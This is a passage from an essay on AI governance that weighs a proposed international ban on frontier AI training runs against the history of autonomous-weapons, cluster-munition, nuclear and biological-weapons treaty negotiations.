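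A ban on autonomous weapons would take almost nothing away from civilians, who would keep the cameras, chips and software that such weapons use. It would forbid only one way of combining them. A frontier ban would stop hospitals and factories, as well as armies, from getting better general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. Their draft lets people keep using existing models, encourages specialised systems such as medical tools, and allows exceptions for larger training runs that its technical body considers safe.

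The June export order showed how hard it can be to restrict only some users of a general-purpose model. The government wanted to deny access to foreigners, but the order led to Americans losing access too.

The same difficulty makes a complete ban easier to enforce, as with Coe and Vaynman's hypothetical ban on all mechanised vehicles. Under a limit on all large training runs, inspectors would not have to determine what a model is for. The interwar powers never tried to ban trucks, presumably because they needed them. Governments would have to want a frontier ban enough to give up the civilian benefits of large training runs.

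Civilian law could also matter most here. If a country already limited the size of civilian training runs, it would have a register of chips and officials who knew how to inspect them, so extending the limit to military data centres would be a smaller step. But none of the three enacted laws creates such a limit, and the existing bans on uses such as social scoring do not require anyone to count chips.

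### Lessons that others have drawn

The most direct comparison is in Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026), a newsletter article written seven months before the November conference. It predicted that the weapons treaty would fail and called the reason for that failure the best predictor of how global AI regulation would fare over the next decade.

The prediction about November was right, but the wider conclusion is too strong. Russia did more than any other state to remove the word "negotiate" from the weapons mandate, but a frontier agreement could begin without Russia's consent and outside the CCW. The outcome of one set of talks also can't predict the next decade, just as the success of the chemical weapons ban in 1992 didn't mean that every later treaty would succeed.

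Part of the pessimistic case carries over. The American frontier measures, like the Pentagon's weapons directive, are rules that the government wrote for itself and can change. China, whose participation is also essential, has mostly avoided commitments in the weapons votes and at the recent summits on military AI.

The pace of the talks may be an even better reason for pessimism. States took thirteen years to agree on a description of the weapons. If the efficiency of training methods kept tripling each year for that long, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million. That trend might not last, but a limit negotiated at the CCW's speed would probably be out of date by the time states agreed on it.

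An article from Uppsala University (2026) on military AI in general finds both a warning and some hope in the weapons talks. It argues that major powers which blocked a verification system for the biological weapons treaty in 2001 are also resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The warning is that military AI could end up with a treaty under which "every state gives itself an A+" because nobody verifies compliance.

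In the Oslo process on cluster munitions, willing states committed to a goal before they negotiated and gave themselves a two-year deadline. That approach could work for autonomous weapons, because each country that joined would give up some weapons. But it is a poor model for frontier AI, because a hundred governments could ban superintelligence in two years and barely affect the companies trying to build it.

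Scher and colleagues in effect reverse the Oslo process by starting with the two strongest powers and using their influence to bring in everyone else. They cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a technology that does not yet exist, though armies hardly needed those lasers. They warn that precedents can show a mechanism is feasible without showing that it will be effective. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker who helped write the draft says states have done similar things before "to some extent", but tells the audience not to conclude that the proposal is normal.

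The nuclear treaties offer a more gradual route. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares many proposed AI treaties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which kept nuclear tests and waste out of Antarctica. Countries accepted that limit easily because they had little interest in testing bombs there. The two superpowers later limited nuclear tests in 1963 and their own missiles in 1972. If easy limits helped produce the harder ones, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions might be a useful start. But the Cuban missile crisis came between the first two treaties, and it may have done more than the Antarctic Treaty to change leaders' minds.

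A comment on *Lessons for AI governance*, a forum post about biological weapons, contains the most defensible version of the optimists' case. The commenter thinks states could plausibly ban research on both autonomous weapons and general AI, because leaders can change their view of the national interest. American policy on biological weapons has changed in both directions without much change in the weapons themselves. Nixon gave them up in 1969, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the proposed system for verifying the international ban.
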